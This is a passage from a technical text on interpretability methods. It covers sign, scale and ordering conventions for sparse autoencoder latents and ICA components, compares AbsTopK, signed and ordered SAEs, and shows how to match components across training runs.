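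Each draw appears once with each sign, so the median output response is 0 before scaling. Turning a rate of −0.5 into +0.25 requires multiplying by −0.5, which also flips the sign of the output response. The median after scaling is 0.1.

Arias and colleagues found the same pattern in the real model. When they gave the shocks variance 1 instead, the output response was symmetric around zero. When they then added only the requirement that the interest rate rise, the positive response returned, almost identical apart from its scale. The response is positive because unexpected movements in the interest rate and in output are positively correlated in the data. When they set that correlation to zero, the immediate response was symmetric even with the sign requirement.

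The symmetric result mixes shocks that raise the interest rate with shocks that lower it, so their effects cancel. It therefore doesn't show that monetary policy has no effect on output. The positive response is better defined because it reflects whether output and the interest rate move in the same direction, and flipping the shock's sign doesn't change that. The bigger problem is calling the shock "monetary policy", since any shock that raises the interest rate qualifies, including a boom in demand that also raises output.

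Economists often want results in percentage points, so Arias and colleagues propose a rule that fixes only the scale, as the old rule seemed to do. It sets the absolute value of the interest rate response to 25 basis points and leaves its sign unrestricted.

### Scale, label and economic restrictions

Arias and colleagues divide restrictions into three types to keep such rules apart. They say "label" instead of "sign" because the sign determines what we call a shock. The same monetary shock is a contraction with one sign and an expansion with the other.

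| Type | Definition | Example from economics | Counterpart in a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Flipping signs never breaks it, and rescaling can make almost any solution satisfy it | Every shock has variance 1 | Every decoder vector has length 1 |
| Label | Rescaling never breaks it, and flipping signs can make almost any solution satisfy it | The monetary shock raises the interest rate | Every source has positive skewness |
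| Economic | Neither rescaling nor flipping affects whether a solution satisfies it | The demand shock moves price and quantity in the same direction | A source moves two measurements in opposite directions |

They prove that any restriction can be split into these three parts as long as it doesn't tie the sign to the scale. For instance, the common rule that sets every diagonal entry of the mixing matrix to 1 combines a scale restriction (each diagonal entry squared is 1) with a label restriction (each diagonal entry is positive). A requirement that a demand shock raise both price and quantity has an economic part (the two move together) and a label part (they move up).

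Scale and label restrictions correspond to gauge fixing, although they may not remove all of the freedom. Economic restrictions are substantive because they can exclude solutions that fit the data equally well.

### What nonnegative activations exclude

We can split the rule that activations are never negative in the same way. Start with dictionaries whose activations may have either sign. The rule then requires that

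1. no latent is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and
2. the sign that each latent does use is positive.

The second part is only a sign convention, since we can flip the sign of any latent that is always zero or negative. The first part restricts which latents are allowed. If a latent is +2 on one input and −2 on another, flipping its sign gives −2 and +2, and rescaling it changes neither sign, so no equivalent description of this latent satisfies the rule.

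Suppose the data contain a direction d of length 1 whose coefficient is +2 on 10% of inputs, −2 on another 10%, and 0 on the remaining 80%. Three dictionaries reproduce this exactly.

| Dictionary | Decoder vectors | Densities | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed latent | d | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two nonnegative latents | d and −d | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 |
| One nonnegative latent and the constant vector −2d | d | 0.9 | 2 |

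The third dictionary shifts the coefficient up by 2, so its values become 4, 0 and 2. Its latent is off only where the coefficient was −2, and its penalty is five times as high, so training would not produce it.

The first two have the same reconstructions, the same penalty and the same average number of active latents. They differ in how many latents they use and in how those latents look to a reader. When latents are ranked by density, the signed latent ranks above a latent with density 0.15, while each of the nonnegative latents ranks below it.

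Two nonnegative latents are also more flexible than one signed latent. Their decoder vectors don't have to be exactly opposite, their encoder rows can respond to unrelated cues, and both can fire on the same input. If the positive and negative values of a coefficient represent separate features, two latents describe them better than one.

### Opposite latents from a one-sided quantity

Dorrell shows that an SAE's training objective can produce two latents with opposite decoder vectors, so finding such a pair doesn't necessarily mean that the language model represents a pair of opposites. Dorrell's toy model reduces each input to a single number x. Its dictionary has nonnegative activations, an L1 penalty, decoder vectors of length 1 and a free constant b.

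If the penalty weight is small, the reconstruction is almost perfect, so the best solution is the one with the smallest penalty. An input at x then needs a total activation of about |x − b|, so the best b is the median of the data, which minimizes the average distance to the inputs. If more than half of the inputs have the lowest value of x, the median is that value, all other inputs lie above it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median generally has inputs on both sides, and the dictionary needs a latent with decoder vector +1 for those above and another with −1 for those below.

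Suppose x can be 0, 1 or 2.

| Share of inputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Penalty with b = 0 | Penalty with b = 1 | Best dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | One latent, active on 40% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 | Two opposite latents, active on 30% and 40% |

In both rows x could be a quantity with no opposite, such as the number of open brackets in a piece of code. It differs between the rows only in how often it is zero. In the second row the optimal dictionary still has two opposite latents, which mean "more than usual" and "less than usual".

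Using more than two latents never helps in this model. Dorrell proves that even a separate cluster of very high values doesn't need its own latent. With more dimensions, the best constant is the point with the smallest average distance to the data, and in a wide enough dictionary each ray of data leading away from that point gets one latent. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four were ever active, one for each arm.

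This fits the opposite pairs among the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. At most half of the data can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent in a pair should be active on more than half of the inputs, and Dorrell notes that the observed densities lie between 10% and 50%. The pairs also disappear when activations are allowed to be negative, as expected if nonnegativity had split a single quantity in two. This doesn't prove that the theory explains the pairs, because the theory is about the L1 objective and the pairs appeared in SAEs with JumpReLU and TopK. Even if the theory does explain them, the data still vary along the line that the two latents share, and the objective determines only whether one latent or two describe that variation.

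### The argument for signed latents

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that nonnegativity breaks up concepts that have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. They start from the classical sparse coding problem, which looks for the activations f that minimise

½‖x − (Df + b)‖² + λR(f),

where the columns of D are the decoder vectors and R is a penalty. A standard method alternates between two steps. It first moves f a little in the direction that reduces the squared error. It then replaces the result u by the nearby vector v that minimises

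½‖v − u‖² + λR(v).

One full-sized step from f = 0 gives u = Dᵀ(x − b). If training chooses a matrix W in place of Dᵀ and a bias in place of −Dᵀb, this is the encoder of an SAE. The second step supplies the nonlinearity, which depends on the penalty.

| Penalty R | Resulting nonlinearity |
|---|---|
| Sum of activations, none negative | ReLU, after subtracting λ from u |
| Number of active latents, none negative | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
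| At most k active latents, none negative | TopK |
| At most k active latents, any sign | AbsTopK |

In the second row, keeping an entry u adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds u²/2, so keeping it is better when u exceeds the threshold √(2λ). In the last row, the best choice is to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If u = (3, −4, 1) and k = 1, TopK returns (3, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, −4, 0).

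The usual SAEs combine sparsity and nonnegativity, but the derivation treats them as separate requirements. Sparsity doesn't imply nonnegativity, so each of the first three penalties adds it as an extra condition. The derivation works equally well with or without that condition, so we can't use it to decide whether to drop the condition.

Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs with JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK usually gave the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of sentences that differed only in that word.

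They also steered two of the models towards safer behaviour, at two layers each. They measured safety with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU. AbsTopK beat the better of the two other SAEs by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on MMLU. A direction computed from labelled examples did slightly better than AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of the four cases.

If an AbsTopK SAE has lower error than a TopK SAE of equal width, that is weak evidence that concepts have two ends. Allowing both signs can lower the error just by making room for more features, even if the features that share a latent are unrelated. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents, one for each sign, can reproduce any AbsTopK SAE exactly, because the k largest entries of u and −u taken together are the k largest absolute values of u.

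### Where AbsTopK reconstructs worse

Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK using the same training recipe, 4,096 latents and k = 40. They used two kinds of artificial data as well as the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. They measured squared error and the similarity of decoder vectors between runs with different random seeds. A similarity of 1 means the vectors are identical up to order and sign.

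| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity, TopK | Similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK had a much lower error on the artificial data, but its error was about 7% higher on Pythia-160M and 8% higher on DINOv2. Its dictionaries were more reproducible in every case. On Pythia-160M, different runs also more often activated the same latents on a given input.

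Nelson and colleagues suggest that a difference in training procedure may explain why their results on real models disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues. The data may also matter. Nelson and colleagues drew their artificial coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, so every true feature took positive and negative values equally often, which is the ideal case for AbsTopK. If most features in real models take only one sign, AbsTopK's advantage would shrink.

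Selecting by absolute value can be a disadvantage if the encoder gives absent concepts large negative values. In the example u = (3, −4, 1), the second concept might be absent, with the −4 caused by other concepts that point away from its encoder row. TopK ignores this value, but AbsTopK selects it and adds −4 times the absent concept's decoder vector. An AbsTopK encoder therefore has to keep its output near zero whenever a concept is absent, while a TopK encoder can output any low value, including a large negative one.

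One of Nelson and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When they gave AbsTopK an encoder that refines its answer in five steps and a penalty on overlap between decoder vectors, its error fell to 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.191 on DINOv2, below TopK's. But they didn't give TopK the same encoder, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on signed activations.

The two papers also report conflicting results on a test that sets latents to zero to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Zhu and colleagues report some of their clearest gains on this test, but Nelson and colleagues got 0.330 for AbsTopK and 0.381 for TopK on Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" for a nonnegative latent. For a latent that runs from "woman" to "man", zero is the midpoint, and setting the latent to zero removes both.

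### Half as many latents

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent of a Gated SAE a dead zone around zero. The latent is off inside the zone, positive above it, and negative below it.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate when this saves space. If a share p of all features comes in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Each latent stores a decoder vector with n entries, plus three extra numbers for the second side. The signed dictionary is smaller in total if

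(1 − p/2)(n + 3) < n, or p > 6/(n + 3).

With n = 2,048, as in their experiments, it is enough for 0.3% of the features to come in pairs.

Tests of the method covered three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active latents per input, a signed SAE with 16,384 latents explained nearly the same share of the variance as a nonnegative Gated SAE with 32,768. The differences ranged from 0.008 in favour of the nonnegative SAE to 0.022 in favour of the signed one.

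Many of the nonnegative latents were dead, so this result doesn't show that one signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones. At the output of a Pythia-1B MLP layer, 74% of the nonnegative SAE's 32,768 latents never fired, leaving about 8,600 working latents, compared with more than 16,000 in the signed SAE. Much of the benefit of signed latents there may come from keeping latents alive. When both SAEs had 16,384 latents, the signed one explained a larger fraction of the variance at the two MLP outputs, by 0.017 and 0.013, and a slightly smaller fraction at both attention outputs.

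At the Pythia-1B MLP output, the nonnegative Gated SAE explained 0.711 of the variance. Of two signed SAEs, AbsTopK explained less (0.666) and a full-width version of the new method explained more (0.741). The three SAEs have different encoders and training losses, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the sign.

### Are the two sides of a latent opposites?

Wieciech and colleagues also tested the claim about concepts directly. They sampled 150 signed latents that fire on both sides, collected 12 texts for each side, and removed the labels and activation strengths. Two language models then described each side and judged whether the two were opposites, only from the same subject area, or unrelated.

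Among the 135 latents on which the judges reached a consensus, only two (1.5%) had recognisably opposite sides. One of them contrasts concrete plural nouns with abstract ones. The judges called the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% when the sides came from different, randomly chosen latents. The share was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for pairs of nonnegative latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors (63%).

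The judges could recognise real opposites, since both labelled all four clear examples correctly. But they agreed with each other only moderately, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, so they may have missed some real contrasts. Even so, signed latents rarely joined two opposites, and pairs of opposite nonnegative latents were rarely the two halves of one concept. At least in models of this size, these results count against both parts of the argument about broken-up concepts.

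A geometric calculation by Wieciech and colleagues helps to explain why unrelated features end up together. If two features never occur on the same input and their directions have a cosine of c, which is zero or negative, one shared decoder vector loses a share

(1 + c)/2

of their combined squared length. Exactly opposite directions lose nothing and perpendicular ones lose half. Training therefore pairs features that point away from each other and don't occur together, and it has no reason to care whether a person would call them opposites.

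The two sides of a signed latent can still have opposite effects on the language model, even if the texts at its two ends have nothing in common. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a strongly positive value, then to a strongly negative one, and compared how the next-token predictions changed. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite changes and −1 means identical ones, signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because a push either way disturbs the model similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite nonnegative latents, driven in opposition, scored between −0.38 and −0.71.

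Which sign of an AbsTopK latent counts as positive is arbitrary, as in ICA. If we reverse the signs of the latent's encoder row, bias and decoder vector, its activation changes sign but not magnitude. AbsTopK therefore still selects it on the same inputs, and its contribution stays the same because the decoder vector has also changed sign. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, "man" and "woman" have opposite signs under either choice, but "man" is positive under only one. A label for a signed latent should describe its positive and negative activations separately, without assuming that they represent opposite concepts.

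### Subtracting the decoder vector of a nonnegative latent

The sign of a nonnegative latent isn't arbitrary, because flipping its decoder vector would require a negative activation to compensate. A positive activation means the encoder has detected the latent's pattern, and zero means it hasn't, or that the selection step kept other latents instead. Researchers still sometimes steer with a negative multiple of the decoder vector and describe the result as the latent's opposite.

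The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on how much the latent contributes before the subtraction. In the two-latent dictionary from the first section, latent A contributes (4, 0) on input 1. Subtracting up to (4, 0) weakens or removes that contribution, so any change in the model's output is an effect of having less of A.

On input 3, feature A is off and the data vector is (0, 6). Subtracting (4, 0) gives (−4, 6). A's encoder row is (2, 0), so its ReLU input is now −8 and its activation is still zero. The SAE's reconstruction is (0, 6) both before and after the subtraction, so the entire change ends up in the reconstruction error, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

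If subtracting latent A's decoder vector from the language model's activations changes the output on a text where A is inactive, this shows that the model responds to the opposite direction, but not that A has a negative meaning. For example, if subtracting the vector of a Golden Gate Bridge latent made a text about cooking gloomy, that wouldn't make gloom the opposite of the bridge.

Two checks make the result easier to interpret. The first is to run the SAE on the changed vector. If another latent with a nearly opposite decoder vector activates, the texts that normally activate it suggest what the subtraction has added. The second is to move the original vector equally far in random directions for comparison, because a large move in almost any direction changes the output somewhat.

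## Does the order of features carry information?

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the data can't determine which latent comes first. Researchers still refer to latents by number, list components from largest to smallest, and sometimes keep only the first part of a dictionary. Whether a latent's position means anything depends on how it was assigned. It may come from random initialisation, from sorting after training, or from a training loss that depends on position.

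### Numbers as addresses

The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Reordering the latents would change this number, so it is only a label for finding the latent in the dictionary file.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that a latent's index carries a little more information than this. For each latent of a TopK SAE, they averaged the indices of the five closest latents and found a roughly diagonal pattern, which they attribute to random initialisation. But standard initialisation draws every latent independently, so latent 500 should be no more similar to latent 501 than to any other. If the five closest latents include the latent itself, its own index makes up a fifth of the average, and the pattern would appear even for random vectors.

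Numbering carries over when one network starts as a copy of another. Sweeney matched the entries of the residual stream between pairs of language models by comparing their values on the same text. Every entry of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the entry with the same number in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model it was made from. With Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate training run, only 0.2% did. An SAE trained further from an existing one should also keep most of its numbering, because training adjusts each latent in place. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds have no shared starting point to link their numbering.

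### Sorting a finished dictionary

ICA users often sort components by explained variance. When the sources are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the total variance of the data is the sum of the squared lengths of the mixing columns. Two columns of lengths 3 and 4, for example, explain 9/25 = 36% and 16/25 = 64% of the variance. These shares are the same in every equivalent description, so "the first component" is short for "the component that explains the most variance".

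For an SAE, "explained variance" needs a fuller definition, because latents can overlap. Suppose two latents each contribute 3 in the same direction on the same input, and the reconstruction is exact. Dropping one raises the squared error from 0 to 9, and dropping the other as well raises it from 9 to 36. The second removal adds three times as much error as the first, although the two contributions are identical.

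Peter and Søgaard sort the latents of trained TopK SAEs so that one can cut the list off at any point and still get a good reconstruction. They call this progressive coding, after image formats that show a rough picture before the whole file has loaded. They trained SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared sorting by density with sorting by average squared activation. Neither order changes the full reconstruction, but sorting by squared activation gave lower error at every length to which they cut the list.

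Squared activations depend on scale, so this sort needs a convention. In the two-latent example, it gives opposite orders on two scales.

| Quantity | A | B | Sorted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared activation, as fitted | 12.8 | 4.5 | A |
| Average squared activation, decoder vectors of length 1 | 3.2 | 18 | B |
| Density | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |

When the decoder vectors have unit length, a latent's average squared activation equals the average squared norm of its contribution. Because the reconstructions in the example are exact and the two decoder vectors are perpendicular, dropping A would raise the average squared error by 3.2, and dropping B would raise it by 18. Sorting on the fitted scale would lead us to keep A and drop B, even though B matters more.

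A latent's rank also depends on the size of the dictionary. Peter and Søgaard found that the first 16,000 or so latents of their largest SAE reconstructed the data better than an SAE trained at that size, but the same number of latents from the sorted middle-sized SAE did better still. They suggest that the largest SAE splits features into several latents. If a latent with an average squared contribution of 8 splits into four latents that fire equally strongly on separate quarters of its inputs, each has an average of 2. All four then rank lower than the original, although the language model has not changed.

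### A sort by neighbours

Yamagiwa and colleagues sort the 300 sources of their word vectors in two ways. The simpler one, their baseline, puts the most skewed source first. Multiplying a source by a positive number doesn't change its skewness, and their sign rule has already made every skewness positive, so a source's position shows how skewed it is compared with the others. The position carries almost no information about meaning. Neighbouring sources average 0.017 on a measure where 1 means that they have the same meaning and 0 means that they are unrelated.

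Axis Tour instead puts sources with related meanings next to each other. It scales each word's list of 300 values to length 1. For each source, it averages the lists of the 100 words with the highest values to get one vector for the source's meaning. It then looks for a closed route through all 300 sources that makes the sum of the cosines between neighbouring vectors as large as possible. This is the travelling salesman problem, and a standard solver takes about a second.

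The average cosine between neighbours rises to 0.244. Axis Tour maximises this quantity, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the order makes sense. Yamagiwa and colleagues also asked four GPT models whether a source was more closely related to the next one in Axis Tour or the next one in the skewness order, and all four chose Axis Tour more often. One stretch of the Axis Tour order runs from Germany through France, Canada, Australia and the English counties to football.

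A source's position number is arbitrary, because the route is closed and has no beginning. Yamagiwa and colleagues cut the route at its weakest link, which puts the source about films at position 238. Travelling in the other direction gives the same total and would put films at position 63. The order carries information only about which sources are neighbours, and this information is incomplete, since each source has only two neighbours on the route and sources with similar meanings can end up far apart.

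### Losses that depend on position

A sort leaves every latent as it was. A training loss that depends on position can change the latents themselves.

Matryoshka SAEs are a common example. Peter and Søgaard's version adds up the reconstruction errors of three nested dictionaries, consisting of the first quarter of the latents, the first half and all of them. Each dictionary adds a group of latents to the one before, and the loss depends on which group a latent belongs to, but not on its place within the group. If four latents are split into two groups of two, for instance, 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 possible orders give the same loss.

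The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the data better than a sorted ordinary SAE at every length Peter and Søgaard tested, but its latents were harder to interpret. When a language model described each latent and then predicted its activations from the description, the predictions were less accurate for the Matryoshka SAE than for ordinary TopK SAEs. Sorting can't make an SAE's latents harder to interpret, because it only changes their order.

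Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, go further and make every position count. Their ordered SAE minimises

p₁‖X − X̂₁‖² + p₂‖X − X̂₂‖² + … + pₘ‖X − X̂ₘ‖²,

where X is the data, X̂ₗ is the reconstruction from the first l latents alone, and the positive weights p add up to 1. TopK first chooses the active latents on each input from the whole dictionary.

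In the two-latent example with equal weights, the full reconstruction has an average error of 0 in either order. The first latent alone leaves an average error of 3.2 if it is B and 18 if it is A. The loss is therefore 1.6 with B first and 9 with A first. An ordinary SAE would have the same loss in both orders.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best solution under this loss is the true dictionary, sorted from the most to the least frequent vector. The theorem assumes that the true dictionary generated the data exactly, with nonnegative activations and at most k of them active per input, and that any set of 2k or fewer of its vectors is linearly independent.

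The theorem is incorrect as stated, because the loss depends on how large a latent's contributions are as well as how often it fires. If A contributed 10 on each of its two inputs instead of 4, the first latent alone would leave an error of 18 with A first and 20 with B first. The loss would therefore be lower with A first, even though B fires more often.

Training for order can blend two similar features into one, so the best solution may not contain the true vectors. Suppose each input is one of two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and each vector appears half the time. Only one latent may be active per input, and the loss is the average of the error with the first latent alone and the error with both latents. The true dictionary reconstructs only half of the inputs with its first latent, so its loss is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. A single latent halfway between the two vectors leaves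 an error of only 0.05 on every input, so if it comes first and the other latent never fires, the loss is 0.05.

### How reproducible the learned order is

Wang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, using ten random seeds. To compare a learned dictionary with the true one, they paired the vectors to maximize the average cosine, then calculated the rank correlation between the paired vectors' positions in the two dictionaries. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

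| SAE | Average cosine with the true vectors | Rank correlation with the true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Ordered | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

These data avoid both problems with the theorem. All features have the same distribution of sizes, so the most frequent ones also contribute the most. Random directions in 80 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so blending features has little benefit. An ordinary SAE can represent everything an ordered one can, so its higher error in the last column means that training stopped well short of the best solution. In a second set of artificial tests, ordered SAEs had higher errors than the others and recovered the features about as consistently, but in a more consistent order. The evidence that ordered SAEs give a more consistent order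 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the rank correlation between two ordered SAEs reached almost 0.8. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups, it was close to 0 over the first 128 latents and about 0.5 after that. Those 128 latents made up the first group, and the loss ignores order within a group, so a correlation near 0 is expected there.

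The early latents of the ordered SAEs were also more similar between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen groups, but the later latents were less similar, and the average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower. Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar reconstruction errors because the ordered ones reconstructed slightly less accurately.

A high rank correlation doesn't always mean that training found an order. On the small model Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs trained on different texts from the same random seed had a correlation close to 1. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents hardly move from their starting values. Those values are the same in both SAEs, so the order of these latents would match regardless of the training text.

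### What happens near a tie

Sorting by an invariant is reliable only when the values are far enough apart. If two components explain almost the same amount of variance in each of two runs, their order may differ between the runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10.1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Y | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Component in first place | 10.1% (X) | 10.0% (Y) | 10.05% |
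| Component in second place | 10.0% (Y) | 9.9% (X) | 9.95% |

"Component 1" is X in the first run and Y in the second. If X and Y have perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), averaging component 1 over the runs gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them and resembles no component in any run. Sorting also slightly distorts the average explained variances. X and Y both average 10.0%, but components 1 and 2 average 10.05% and 9.95%, because whichever of X and Y is higher in a run is placed first.

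Many latents in a large dictionary have nearly equal average squared activations. Peter and Søgaard found that these averages are roughly proportional to 1/rank, except among the least used latents, where they fall faster. On such a curve, the latents at ranks 10 and 11 differ by 10%, but those at ranks 10,000 and 10,001 differ by only 0.01%. A tiny change in the data is enough to swap neighboring latents that far down the list.

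Sign rules have the same weakness. If a source has a skewness of 0.02 in one run and −0.02 in the next, the rule that makes skewness positive gives its column opposite signs in the two runs, and the two columns average to zero. This can easily happen by chance. For a roughly bell-shaped source, the standard error of the skewness is about √(6/n), or 0.024 with 10,000 inputs. A source with a true skewness of 0.02 would then get the wrong sign in about a fifth of samples. Averaged over many samples, its column would point the right way but have only 60% of its proper length.

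### Why no sorting rule avoids the jumps

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for several common kinds of equivalence, no continuous rule can pick one member of each equivalence class. Picking one member of each class is gauge fixing in the sense used here. A continuous rule never jumps, so a small enough change in the input always causes only a small change in the chosen description.

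Sorting single numbers is continuous. In descending order, the list (10.1, 10.0) stays the same and (9.9, 10.0) becomes (10.0, 9.9), so each position in the sorted list changes by only 0.1. But Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous rule exists for ordering n points with d coordinates each if both n and d are greater than 1. This result applies when each item consists of several numbers, such as an explained variance together with a vector.

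A case with two points shows why. If a rule lists (1, 0) before (−1, 0), rotating both points half a turn around the origin leads to a contradiction. The points never meet, so a continuous rule must keep the same moving point first, and that point ends up at (−1, 0). But the pair occupies the same positions as before, so the rule must still list (1, 0) first. This problem doesn't arise on a line, because two points can't swap places without meeting.

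Dym and colleagues also cover rotations and reflections of n points in d dimensions.

| Descriptions that count as equivalent | No continuous rule exists if |
|---|---|
| All orders of the n points | n > 1 and d > 1 |
| All rotations and reflections | n > d, with d at least 1 |
| Rotations only | n ≥ d, with d at least 2 |

The conditions for rotations and reflections are exact, since continuous rules exist in the other cases. With d = 1, the only reflection flips the sign of all n numbers at once, so no continuous rule can choose the sign of a vector with two or more entries, such as a mixing column. For a single number, taking the absolute value is a continuous rule.

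Each latent has many numbers attached to it, so the theorem on orders applies to dictionaries whatever quantity we sort by. It guarantees only that for some dictionaries, an arbitrarily small change can make the order jump. If we sort by explained variance and the values are all well separated, small errors don't change the order. Scaling decoder vectors to unit length, by contrast, is continuous except at zero.

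Dym and colleagues propose averaging a calculation's results over several orders, with weights that shrink to zero as an order approaches a tie. They tested this on handwritten digits, each given as 100 points in random order. A network that sorted the points from left to right recognised 85.6% of the digits. Weighted averages over 25 sampled orders reached 88.4% and 88.7%, though a single sampled order gave about 75%. Averaging helps someone who needs one number from the whole set of latents, but it doesn't help to name them, because an average of two latents is again a blend.

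### Where a convention puts its boundary

The choice among equivalent descriptions can also spoil error estimates. Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha (2007), in *Normalization in Econometrics*, argue that a convention determines the shape of a confidence interval as well as the estimate in its middle. Their simplest example is the model

y = σε,

where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve. The data look the same for σ and −σ, so one has to choose, and the sensible rule is σ > 0.

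Suppose a deliberately bad rule makes σ positive if its size is below 2 and negative otherwise. This rule also picks exactly one number from each pair, so it is a valid gauge fixing. If the data show that the size of σ is between 1.8 and 2.2, the confidence interval under the sensible rule runs from 1.8 to 2.2. Under the bad rule, it splits into two pieces, 1.8 to 2 and −2.2 to −2. Estimates from repeated samples would then form two clusters, and their average could be near 0, a value the data rule out.

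To avoid this, Hamilton and colleagues propose the identification principle, under which the boundary of the allowed values should lie where the model is locally unidentified, meaning that equivalent values are arbitrarily close to each other. If a value and its negative are equivalent, zero meets this condition because values such as 0.01 and −0.01 are nearly equal, while 2 does not because its only equivalent is −2.

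Sorting by explained variance breaks this principle. The order switches at the boundary where X and Y explain the same amount of variance, but their vectors can still be perpendicular there, so the two orders give very different descriptions. A sign rule based on skewness has its boundary at skewness 0, where a column and its negative are still twice the column's length apart. Dym and colleagues' result shows that some boundary of this kind is unavoidable, so the practical aim is to keep it away from the estimates.

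Scale rules can also behave badly near a boundary. Gao discusses a common practice in choice models, where researchers divide all coefficients by the absolute value of the first. This works badly when the first coefficient is close to zero. For example, when M is large, the vectors (1, M) and (1, 2M) point in almost the same direction, but this scaling leaves them a distance M apart.

| M | Distance between the vectors | Angle between them |
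|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.8° |
| 100 | 100 | 0.29° |

As M grows, the vectors point in ever more similar directions while the distance between them goes to infinity, so two estimates that nearly agree in direction can be far apart. Researchers often limit the coefficients to some maximum M to keep the mathematics manageable, but this implicitly excludes every direction whose first coefficient is too small. Scaling the vector to length 1 avoids both problems, because a nonzero vector always has a nonzero length.

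Dividing each decoder vector by one chosen entry would cause the same trouble for a dictionary user. If that entry is the first, the nearly identical vectors (0.01, 1) and (0.02, 1) would become (1, 100) and (1, 50). A small error that changed (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) would change the result from (1, 100) to (1, −100).

### Matching instead of sorting

We can compare two runs without sorting either of them. We match each component in one run with its counterpart in the other, using everything we know about the components, not just their rank. In the example with 10.1% and 10.0%, X and Y explain almost the same variance, but they are easy to tell apart by their vectors or by the inputs on which they are large.

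A standard method starts from the correlations between activations on the same inputs. Here are example correlations for three ICA sources. Run 2 recovered the first two with the opposite sign.

| | Run 2, source a | Run 2, source b | Run 2, source c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, source 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Run 1, source 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 1, source 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The method chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum of absolute correlations. Pairing 1 with a, 2 with b and 3 with c gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, which is the maximum. The correlations for a and b are negative, so those two need flipping. Without the absolute values, the correct pairing would score only −0.9, and the method would instead pair 1 with b and 2 with a, which scores 1.1. Trying every pairing would take far too long for thousands of components, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one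 efficiently.

Sweeney measured how much the absolute values matter in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that use RMSNorm. Sweeney randomly reordered the entries of the residual stream and flipped about half of their signs, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Matching by ordinary correlation recovered between 49.4% and 49.9% of the order. Matching by absolute correlation recovered all of the order and all of the signs. Sweeney also proves that more data can't fix the ordinary method when the entries are uncorrelated. If an entry has changed sign, its correlation with its true partner is the most negative, so the method matches the entry to a different one.

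ICA sources and the signed latents of an AbsTopK SAE have the same freedom of sign, so absolute correlation is the right choice for matching them. For a ReLU SAE, ignoring the sign can produce wrong matches. These SAEs often contain two latents with opposite decoder vectors, d and −d. If we match latents by the absolute cosine of their decoder vectors, both latents fit both counterparts perfectly, so we can't tell which is which. The plain cosine is 1 for the correct partner and −1 for the wrong one. Neither cosines nor correlations change when we rescale a latent by a positive number, so matching doesn't require a scale convention.

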